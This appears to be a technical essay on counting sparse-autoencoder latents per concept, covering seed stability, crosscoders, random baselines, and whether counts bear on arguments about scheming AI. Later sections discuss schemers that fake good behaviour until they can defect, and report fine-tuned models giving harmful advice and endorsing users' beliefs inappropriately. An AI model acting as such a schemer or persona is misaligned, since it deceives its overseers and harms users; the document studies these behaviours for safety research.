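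Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, offer a more independent measure, based on how early in a network a feature becomes readable. They use *V-information*, which is the information that a limited family of predictors, called $\mathcal{V}$, can extract. An encrypted image contains the same information as the original, for example, but a linear probe would find it much harder to extract. For a feature $z$ and a network with $n$ layers, the complexity score is

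$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big),$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, and the predictors are linear probes. The score is low if a probe can read the feature from the first layers onward, and high if it can do so only near the end.

Fel and colleagues scored 10,000 dictionary entries for complexity, all from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. Entries for sky, sea and watermarks were among the simplest, and those for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. The score correlated at about 0.5 with how late in training a feature became readable, which is some evidence that the score measures difficulty. It can overestimate complexity if an early layer stores a feature in a form that later layers can use but a linear probe can't read.

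An analyst could check feature counts by computing the score from human labels for each concept instead of dictionary entries, so that it wouldn't depend on an SAE. The score should also depend less on how strongly the model represents a concept, since a linear probe can amplify a weak signal. The analyst could then check whether, among many concepts of similar frequency, those with higher scores also have higher counts. Fel and colleagues scored single entries and didn't count how many belong to each concept, so their results don't show whether the two are related.

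Even a sound feature count might differ from the score, because the score measures how much computation a concept takes, not how many parts it has. A beach scene might involve separate latents for sky, sea and sand that all become readable early. By contrast, parity (whether an odd number of inputs are 1) is a single yes-or-no property but takes more steps to compute.

Artificial data would allow a stricter test of the other influences on a count. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activation vectors from 16,384 known features. Their base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of samples, and about two thirds of them belong to hierarchies. Each feature has one direction, so its correct count is 1. Any differences between the features' counts would have to come from frequency, hierarchy, correlation or the SAE itself.

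Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, which leaves at least three quarters of the features without a latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the first 4,096 features. Counting the latents for every feature would test that assumption and measure how strongly frequency biases the counts. The counts couldn't show whether harder features get more latents, because no network has to compute these features. To test that, someone could train SAEs on the small networks from Lampinen and colleagues, who chose how hard each feature was, and see whether the easy or the hard feature gets more latents.

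## Comparing counts between dictionaries and between models

The comparisons in the previous section used a single dictionary. Retraining the SAE can change the counts even when the model, data and settings stay the same, because training starts from random weights and different starting weights lead to different dictionaries.

### The same model with a different seed

A random seed is the number that determines those starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed.

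The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

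Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the same model and data with different random seeds. In one comparison, only 42% of the latents were shared, and for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another SAE responded to fragments of words, often in other languages.

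Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. They matched each latent to the most similar one in every other dictionary, so two latents could share a partner, but this made almost no difference to the results. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They also tried other SAE designs:

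| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between SAEs with ReLU activations, smaller dictionaries, lower values of $k$ or longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three Top-K SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of $k$. The share of latents with a match in both other runs was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, most latents were hardly ever active, but even among the others, only about 16% were stable.

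Agreement doesn't show that a dictionary is right, though. The ReLU SAEs in the table are the most repeatable but reconstruct the activations worst. Absorption could also recur in every run, because it lowers the training loss regardless of the starting weights.

### A more consistent method

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the disagreement to the encoder. An SAE's encoder calculates all the activation values in one step. These values are often not the best ones for the current dictionary, so training adjusts the dictionary to fit poor values. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation vector, it searches for the sparse set of values that reconstructs the vector best, recalculates the chosen values without the sparsity penalty, and then updates the dictionary. It also penalizes latents that are active together and point in similar directions.

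Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two vision models and two small language models, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. After one-to-one matching, ConSDL directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activation values had an average correlation of 0.78. For six SAE designs, the averages were about 0.71 and 0.57. These are average similarities, so they can't be compared with the 42% of latents that were shared. The best SAE design for each measure came closer to ConSDL, especially on directions, where ConSDL was only 1.9% better.

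One test comes close to measuring whether feature counts are repeatable. It groups the latents of one dictionary by direction, assigns the latents from other runs to the nearest group, and compares the group sizes. For the vision model CLIP, the rank correlation between runs was 0.95 with ConSDL and 0.22 with Matryoshka SAEs. If each group were a concept, a new seed would largely preserve the ranking of concepts by feature count with ConSDL but reorder most of them with a Matryoshka SAE.

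But a repeatable count can still depend on the method and the dictionary size. A ReLU SAE for CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, which resembled five ConSDL latents for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. A small ConSDL dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, and a dictionary four times as large had six similar ones, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes. (The larger dictionaries also had more active latents.)

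### Giving a count an error bar

An analyst can measure the effect of the seed by training several SAEs that differ only in seed and applying the same counting rule to each. Suppose five such dictionaries give counts of 3, 5, 4, 6 and 7 for concept A, and 6, 4, 8, 7 and 5 for concept B. Someone who trained only the first would conclude that B takes twice as many latents as A. Across all five, B's average is higher by 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4, so these counts don't show which concept has more latents.

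The share of matching latents can't replace this calculation, because two dictionaries can divide a concept differently and still give it the same number of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents lie in much the same subspace in every run, though their individual directions change. In artificial data, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time, so the latents in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others reappeared in nearly all. A count of the latents in the plane might be more stable than the latents themselves.

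The error bar would also be too narrow if only the seed varied. Lim and colleagues note that using the same data in the same order probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different text and found that they shared only some directions. Comparing SAEs within a public collection may not show how much the seed matters. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

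Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute for training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute. They used six statistics of a single dictionary to predict which latents would reappear, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely a latent's direction resembled those of its ten nearest neighbors. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable. Such predictions could show which latents in a count are doubtful, but not how much the count itself would vary.

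### Equal settings for unequal models

Comparing a concept's count in two different models requires matching more than the counting rule.

| What to match | Usual choice | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Same relative depth, such as halfway | How early each model combines a concept's parts |
| Dictionary size | Same multiple of the number of dimensions | How many features each model has per dimension |
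| L0 | Same number of active latents per token | How many features are present on a token |
| Reconstruction | Same share of variance explained | Which concepts the missing part belongs to |
| Training text | Same text for both SAEs | How each model divides the text into tokens |

Lim and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes using the same settings for each: the layer halfway through the model, 16 latents per dimension, and 64 active latents. The dictionary therefore had 8,192 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Pythia-410M.

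These choices are reasonable, but they don't guarantee equally detailed dictionaries. Suppose the smaller model had 20,000 features and the larger one 100,000, and each latent captured one feature, starting with the most common. The smaller model's dictionary would cover 41% of its features, and the larger model's 16%. If a concept had ten features in each model, some common and some rare, its count would be about 4 in the smaller model and 2 in the larger. The larger model would appear to represent the concept more simply only because its dictionary left out more of the features. A dictionary of 41,000 latents for the larger model would correct this, but choosing that size requires knowing how many features each model has.

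Once a researcher fixes the dictionary size and L0, reconstruction quality also depends on the model and the training. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs for four language models with about a billion parameters each, and the variance explained ranged from 81% for Llama 3.2 to 87% for Gemma 3. Raising L0 for Llama might close the gap, but then L0 would differ between the models. Following Bereska and colleagues' advice to compare effective numbers only under identical SAE settings therefore removes some differences but leaves others, such as reconstruction quality.

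Latents are also harder to match between two models than between two seeds, because their directions lie in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can instead compare how the latents activate on the same text, but SAE quality affects such comparisons too. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two SAEs for Pythia-70M that differ in training data and probably in quality. Only about 4.6% of the latent pairs passed the paper's filters, compared with 20% to 30% for pairs of SAEs from a single public collection.

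### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single set of latents on several models, so that every count uses the same units. A *crosscoder* does this for two models, often a base model and a version trained further as a chatbot. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes an activation vector from each.
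2. An encoder converts the two vectors into a single list of activation values, $z$.
3. Each latent $j$ has two directions, $d_j^A$ for model A and $d_j^B$ for model B. The crosscoder uses the same activation values with each set of directions to reconstruct the two vectors.
4. Training minimizes both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^B\rVert_2\right).$$

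A latent's directions for models A and B no longer have a fixed length. If its direction for B is close to zero in length, the latent contributes almost nothing to B's reconstruction, so researchers assign it to A alone. If both directions have similar lengths, researchers treat the latent as shared. A shared latent adds one to the concept's count in both models, so the counts can differ only because of latents assigned to a single model.

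*Universal SAEs* use a separate encoder for each model, so an analyst can see which latents each model activates by itself. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6,144 latents on three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, a standard image classifier). In each training step, they encoded the activations of one randomly chosen model, used the resulting values to reconstruct the activations of all three, and updated the chosen model's encoder and decoder. A latent is therefore most useful for reconstruction if it means the same thing in every model.

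More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models, and others were active mainly in two. Models can activate a latent equally often but on different images. On average, when a given model activated a latent, all three did in only 27% to 34% of cases. For roughly the 100 most important latents, the share was above half.

The shared dictionary also differed from those of SAEs trained on each model separately. Although a cosine similarity of 0.5 was enough for a match, only 23% of its latents matched one in the SAE for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2, and 38% for ViT. Thasarathan and colleagues explain that joint training favors concepts that all the models represent. A concept that only DINOv2 represents in detail could therefore get fewer latents in the shared dictionary than in DINOv2's own.

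Ognev and colleagues' design, SharedSAE, goes further by choosing one set of active latents for all four models. It scales each model's activation values so that no model dominates, then adds them up to choose the set. In half of the training steps, the choice is based on the values from a single random model, so that the dictionary also works for one model at a time. SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. To measure how many models use a latent, Ognev and colleagues applied the inverse of the summed squares from the section on effective numbers, which is 4 if all four models use the latent equally often and 1 if only one uses it. Most latents scored close to 4.

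If nearly every latent in a shared dictionary works for all the models, a concept will have nearly the same count in each. Some of that agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards latents that work for every model, so a shared dictionary can hide differences between models. Separate dictionaries can exaggerate them. Ognev and colleagues partly address this by freezing the finished dictionary and fitting a new encoder and decoder to a model not used to create it. In most of these tests, the new model's reconstruction was nearly as good as with its own SAE, so the dictionary isn't limited to the original four models.

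Latents in the shared dictionary are a common unit, but they may be the wrong unit for counting concepts. Ognev and colleagues found two latents for "United" there and concluded that latent counts overstate the number of concepts.

### Latents wrongly assigned to one model

In a crosscoder, the difference between two models' counts depends entirely on which latents are assigned to only one model, so mistakes in that assignment can greatly distort it. Minder and colleagues identified two such mistakes, both caused by the sparsity penalty.

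The sparsity penalty can shrink a latent's direction for one model to zero even though that model represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ in a model and the latent contributes $c$ to the reconstruction. The loss for that model is $(a - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent contributes 0.8 in a chat model where the concept has strength 1, but nothing in a base model where it has strength 0.15. The latent then appears specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

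In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in the two models. If a concept has strength 1 in both, a shared latent adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty. Separate latents for each model add $\lambda$ each, so the total is the same and the penalty doesn't push training toward the shared latent. The crosscoder might also use a combination of several latents for the concept in the base model, so the base model's count could be higher than the chat model's even if both models represent the concept identically.

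To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each latent that seemed to belong only to the chat model and calculated the scaling factor that best fits it to the base model's activations. They then divided this factor by the same figure for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. They applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction, to detect decoupling, and to its error, to detect shrinkage.

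With the usual penalty, a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B assigned 3,176 latents to the chat model alone, and most of them failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder made far fewer such errors. It has no penalty that shrinks the directions, and it limits how many latents can be active, so two separate latents use two places where a shared one uses one. Even then, the method can't distinguish a latent that is new in the chat model from one that existed before and now activates on different inputs.

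Comparing models with different architectures raises a further problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, note that ordinary crosscoders favor shared latents because those reduce the error for both models at once. Their alternative reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training. On artificial data, this method found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it usually also mislabeled more latents as exclusive to one model.

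One study compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reserved 5% of the dictionary for latents exclusive to one model. The reserved part included several narrow latents for pro-China narratives in Qwen, where an ordinary crosscoder had found a single broad one. The narrower latents help researchers find differences between models, but Qwen's count for "pro-China narratives" then depends partly on how much of the dictionary is reserved.

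### Random models and random dictionaries

A count might also have little to do with what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training SAEs on the randomized models. For the larger models, another language model could describe what the latents responded to about as accurately as it could for the trained versions. This accuracy fell to near chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify.

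In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they mostly stayed limited to one token or a few. An analyst could therefore find a latent for the word "short" in a network that has learned nothing, and a count based on such latents would reflect the text rather than the model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE instead. It tests SAEs whose decoder directions stay fixed at random values, SAEs whose encoder stays random, and the SAEs from the first section, whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for a concept classified examples with an average accuracy of 0.69 in these restricted SAEs and 0.72 in ordinary ones. The paper attributes the restricted SAEs' accuracy to their tens of thousands of latents,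 some of which will correlate with almost any concept. A probe-based count of 1 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit the model itself uses.

A better test is whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Two dictionaries with fixed random directions would also have few matching latents. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, and no pair of latents reached a similarity of 0.7.

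A count can be stable across dictionaries even if the latents aren't. Two random dictionaries might both need about five latents to recognize a concept, so a narrow error bar doesn't show that the count depends on what the SAEs learned. To test that, an analyst would have to apply the same counting rule, with the same examples, to three groups of SAEs: ordinary ones with several seeds, ones trained on a randomized copy of the model, and ones with random directions. Suppose rankings of 50 concepts by count correlate at 0.8 between ordinary SAEs with different seeds. If their correlation with the randomized model's ranking is nearly as high, the counts mostly reflect the text and the choice of examples. If it is nearly as high for SAEs with random directions, the counts may still reflect how the model arranges its activations, but the learned dictionary adds little.

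To beat these baselines, counts from the ordinary SAEs would have to agree with one another clearly more than with counts from either control. For probe-based counts, the probe should also need fewer SAE latents than random directions to reach the same score. Concepts that depend on context, such as whether a statement is sarcastic, would make a stronger test than single words or first letters, because a random network preserves information about individual tokens but hasn't learned to combine their meanings.

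## What a feature count could say about the complexity of an AI system's goal

Even if a feature count beat these baselines, it would be relevant to the debate about scheming only if it measured the right kind of simplicity. In *Simplicity arguments*, part of a report on scheming, Carlsmith (2023) examines what "simple" could mean in that debate and estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be.

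### How simpler goals could favor schemers

Carlsmith compares models that all get high reward in training, but for different reasons. One pursues the goal its developers specified, another pursues only reward, and a third, a schemer, behaves well only to serve a long-term goal of its own. Many different goals could motivate scheming, and some may be very simple. A model that isn't a schemer needs a more specific goal. If the developers want it to "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way", that goal is probably more complex than the simplest one that would motivate scheming. Training that favors simple goals would then favor schemers. The gap in complexity would be much smaller if the developers only wanted the model to collect gold coins in a game.

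Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose analysis Carlsmith discusses, measures simplicity by how long the network's algorithm would be if it were rewritten in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters (learned weights) that the network uses, because a network has a limited number of them. If it uses fewer for its goal, it has more left for other things that raise its reward. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to think that training favors simplicity. Some people use "simple" to mean "likely", but Carlsmith sets this usage aside because it would make it true by definition that training favors simple goals.

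Hubinger's analysis treats a model as a world model, a procedure for choosing actions, and a goal, and adds up their complexities:

$$K_{\text{total}} \approx K_{\text{world model}} + K_{\text{procedure}} + K_{\text{goal}}.$$

It assumes that schemers and other models have the same first two terms, so only the goal makes a difference. Carlsmith isn't sure about this, because a schemer also has to work out when to behave and when to defect, and that reasoning may take extra parameters. In a later exchange, Carlsmith called this extra work more important than the advantage of simpler goals.

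### A million parameters or fifty

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty", and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, though a single concept could take more. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity, by leaving honesty out of its goal.

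A schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its developers want in order to fake it. The relevant measure is therefore the extra complexity of turning a concept the model already has into a goal. Hubinger sometimes describes this as adding a pointer to part of the world model. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't clear why aiming at wabi-sabi should take more parameters than aiming at pleasure.

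A feature count might indicate how complex a goal is if the model stored its concepts in something like a numbered database. Pointing to entry 15 takes about 4 bits, and pointing to entry 125,355 takes about 17. Carlsmith thinks the simplicity argument for expecting scheming works best in roughly this form, though he doesn't take the database literally. If the specified goal is entry 12,634 and one of the first 100 entries would motivate scheming, the pointer to the schemer's goal is at least 7 bits shorter.

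Carlsmith also estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts (about a million billion) that could become goals, 50 bits are enough to give each one a different label. If the simplest goal of a model that isn't a schemer has a label of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

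Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on how training favors simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But in some theories, each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, so a difference of 50 bits changes the probability by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Carlsmith mentions one such result, the Levin bound, which limits how likely random weights are to implement a complex function, but he suspects that it may rule out almost nothing. A complexity score for goals is therefore of little use unless we also know how strongly training favors simplicity, and there is no known way to convert feature counts into parameters or bits.

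If training selected very strongly for simplicity, it should also produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, which might be to maximize the amount of hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. A schemer's goal could instead be related to something prominent in training, perhaps because prominent concepts are simpler to adopt as goals. But the specified goal and reward are also prominent in training, so they would have the same advantage.

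### Which of these a feature count measures

A feature count describes how a concept appears in the activations at one layer, so it comes closest to measuring how much capacity the model uses to represent the concept. It measures this only loosely, because it leaves out the weights that compute the concept in earlier layers.

Suppose an analyst finds 100 latents for "honesty" and one for "hydrogen", and wants to compare a model that aims to be honest with a schemer that aims to maximize hydrogen. The schemer needs the concept of honesty, and the honest model presumably knows about hydrogen. Both models could therefore have all 101 latents. The difference of 99 is between the two concepts, and it doesn't show which of them adds less complexity when a model adopts it as a goal.

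In a simple case, the count doesn't affect that cost at all. Suppose a model rates each plan by a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector $x$:

$$U(x) = w \cdot x.$$

The model can aim at hydrogen by setting the weights $w$ to the direction of the hydrogen latent, or at honesty by setting them to the sum of the 100 honesty directions. If the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, $w$ has 4,096 entries in both cases. The goal with more latents might still be harder to learn, for instance if most training examples activate only a few of them, but it would then require more training data, not more parameters.

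The number of bits needed to name a latent, about 21 in a dictionary of 2 million, looks more like the length of a pointer. But those bits encode the latent's number in the SAE, and the model doesn't use that numbering.

A feature count might also indirectly measure how long a pointer to a concept must be, if concepts that are simple to represent are also simple to point to. But a common concept could have a short pointer and a high count. An efficient database would give its shortest addresses to the concepts that the model uses most, and SAEs tend to divide common concepts, such as San Francisco, among more latents.

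### Whether there is a goal to measure

All of this assumes that a model contains a goal separate from the rest of it. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject that assumption. They defend *goal reductionism*. On this view, a goal is a label people use to summarize a pattern of behavior, and the network itself has many habits that different situations trigger. They add that a general-purpose planner with an exchangeable goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another. Training a whole network for its task usually works better.

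They also argue that an explicit goal inside a system may not describe what the system does. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to generate many treatment plans, then pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. An analyst could count the latents for "malpractice suit" in such a system and learn little about its behavior.

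Carlsmith replies that some goals clearly do explain behavior. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to be there, and they represent both that goal and how the ticket serves it. A model that plans in this way would have a goal in a fairly strong sense. Carlsmith also grants that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a weak sense. In that case, the objection applies equally to feature counts and to the simplicity argument, because counting a goal's features and comparing the simplicity of goals both require a separable goal.

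Belrose and Pope have a separate objection to the simplicity argument. A network that memorizes its training examples could use a very simple function everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. By the same reasoning, training should favor memorization, yet networks usually generalize. Carlsmith answers that fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated function doesn't seem simple. This is a fair reply, since the program would need both functions and a rule for switching between them. But a schemer that changes its behavior once it has the chance also needs such a rule, unless the rule follows from general reasoning the model already does.

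*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goals objectively, whether from behavior or from a model's internals. Its standard example is a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse's goal might be cheese, mozzarella, a particular piece of mozzarella, or not being hungry, and these descriptions can all fit the same runs. An analyst would have to choose one description before collecting examples for a feature count, and "mozzarella" and "food" would probably have different latents.

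The mouse may not represent its goal. It might have learned to look for something yellow, in which case the analyst would find latents for "yellow" and none for "cheese". Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on real mice, whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A count of zero for the goal would then be correct, but it wouldn't mean the goal is simple.

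Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify the task from a network's weights. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognize it. This is weak evidence about SAEs, because the probes were trained on raw weights instead of activations, and sorting points into two classes is hardly a goal in the sense that matters for scheming. But if networks can implement the same goal in many ways, the feature count for that goal may also vary from one network to another.

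### Latents that change a model's behavior

Some studies come closer to measuring how much a goal adds to a model, because they compare the model before and after brief fine-tuning, during which its world model has presumably changed little. These studies examine *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave much more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) caused it in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For example, the resulting models would suggest robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

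They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer. Using 44 prompts that might elicit misbehavior, they measured how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning. They tested 1,000 latents with large increases by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. They then selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

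The strongest of the ten latents was a "toxic persona" latent, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, and some fiction in general.

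The ten latents are not interchangeable. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent's effect matched any of these patterns. "Misalignment" is a category in the grading instructions that covers malicious intent as well as illegal or unethical advice, and given these differences, it is probably not one concept with ten parts.

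Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer rather than an example to imitate. They suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits Carlsmith's account, in which a goal can be simple to specify by pointing to a concept the model already has. But reversing the misalignment also took little training. A model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code recovered after 35 small training steps on secure code, and nearly recovered after 35 steps on good health advice. So the results don't show that the misaligned behavior is simpler than the intended one.

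*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates the study in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. The researchers averaged each model's activations just before it started to answer, calculated how fine-tuning on bad medical advice changed that average, and selected the 200 latents whose directions best matched the change. They then chose ten from each model by hand, using steering results and descriptions written by Claude. One of the Llama latents responds to prompts to play an evil character, and another responds to psychological manipulation.

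Setting the ten latents to zero reduced misalignment significantly but didn't eliminate it. The ten latents in Llama also match only a small part of the change. The best match has a cosine similarity of 0.134, and if all ten directions were perpendicular, together they would account for about 11% of the change's squared length. These latents also became more active, though less so, in a model fine-tuned on *good* medical advice, so some of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

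### One latent or a hundred

Latents whose activation rises the most need not be the ones that cause the misbehavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore select latents by their estimated effect on the model's output. For a given answer, let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on that answer, which shows how small changes to $a_t$ would make the answer less likely. The *attribution* of latent $i$ is

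$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

A latent's attribution is large if the activation has more of the latent's direction than usual and that direction makes the answer more likely. The formula approximates the effect of resetting the direction to its average level, because testing this separately for each of 2 million latents would take too long. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt, subtract the corresponding average for a well-behaved answer to the same prompt, and keep the 100 latents with the largest difference.

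They studied two misbehaviors. The first was emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which they studied using 35 pairs of good and bad answers. The second was a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, which they studied using 148 pairs. In both cases, many of the top 100 latents could steer a model towards the misbehavior or away from it, but the same latent ranked first. It also had the largest effect on both misbehaviors when they steered well-behaved models, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. They call it the "provocative" latent because it responds to heated political writing and makes the model's answers aggressive and extreme.

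One latent can be enough to control a behavior that a hundred latents contribute to. In a simplified example, a model misbehaves whenever the contributions of 100 latents add up to at least 60. Each latent contributes 1 in the misaligned model and 0 in the aligned model. Raising a single latent's contribution to 60 makes the aligned model misbehave. Stopping the misaligned model by setting latents to zero takes 41 of them, which lowers the total to 59. Lowering one latent's contribution by 41 has the same effect. The counts of 1, 41 and 100 are all correct for the same behavior, but they measure different things about it.

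The count of 1 doesn't measure the complexity of a goal, because the latent specifies very little of what the model does. It promotes both malicious advice and excessive agreement, which are different behaviors, so it can't specify either one. The prompt and the rest of the network supply the details. In Carlsmith's terms, the latent is more like a pointer than a representation, although it points to a style of writing, not to an outcome the model is trying to bring about.

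The count of 100 is the number of latents that the researchers decided to keep, so it doesn't measure the complexity of a goal either. Not all of these latents had an effect. Many of the highest-ranked ones are close in meaning, with associated words such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy", "satan" and "immoral", and a smaller dictionary might have combined some of them. Other latents may affect how the model phrases a bad answer without affecting whether it gives one.

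### Blocking twenty latents

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether training can produce the same misbehavior without a chosen set of latents. They identified 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and reduce misalignment when steered. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of these latents moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated prompts. With the strongest penalty, this fell to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other subjects, including health and law. Penalizing random latents did not have this effect.

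Penalizing more than 20 latents reduced misalignment further, so these results don't show that misalignment takes only about 20 latents in this dictionary. When fine-tuning continued for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new latents in the same layer of the resulting model that could steer its misbehavior. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower, but the researchers don't report that it prevented the return altogether.

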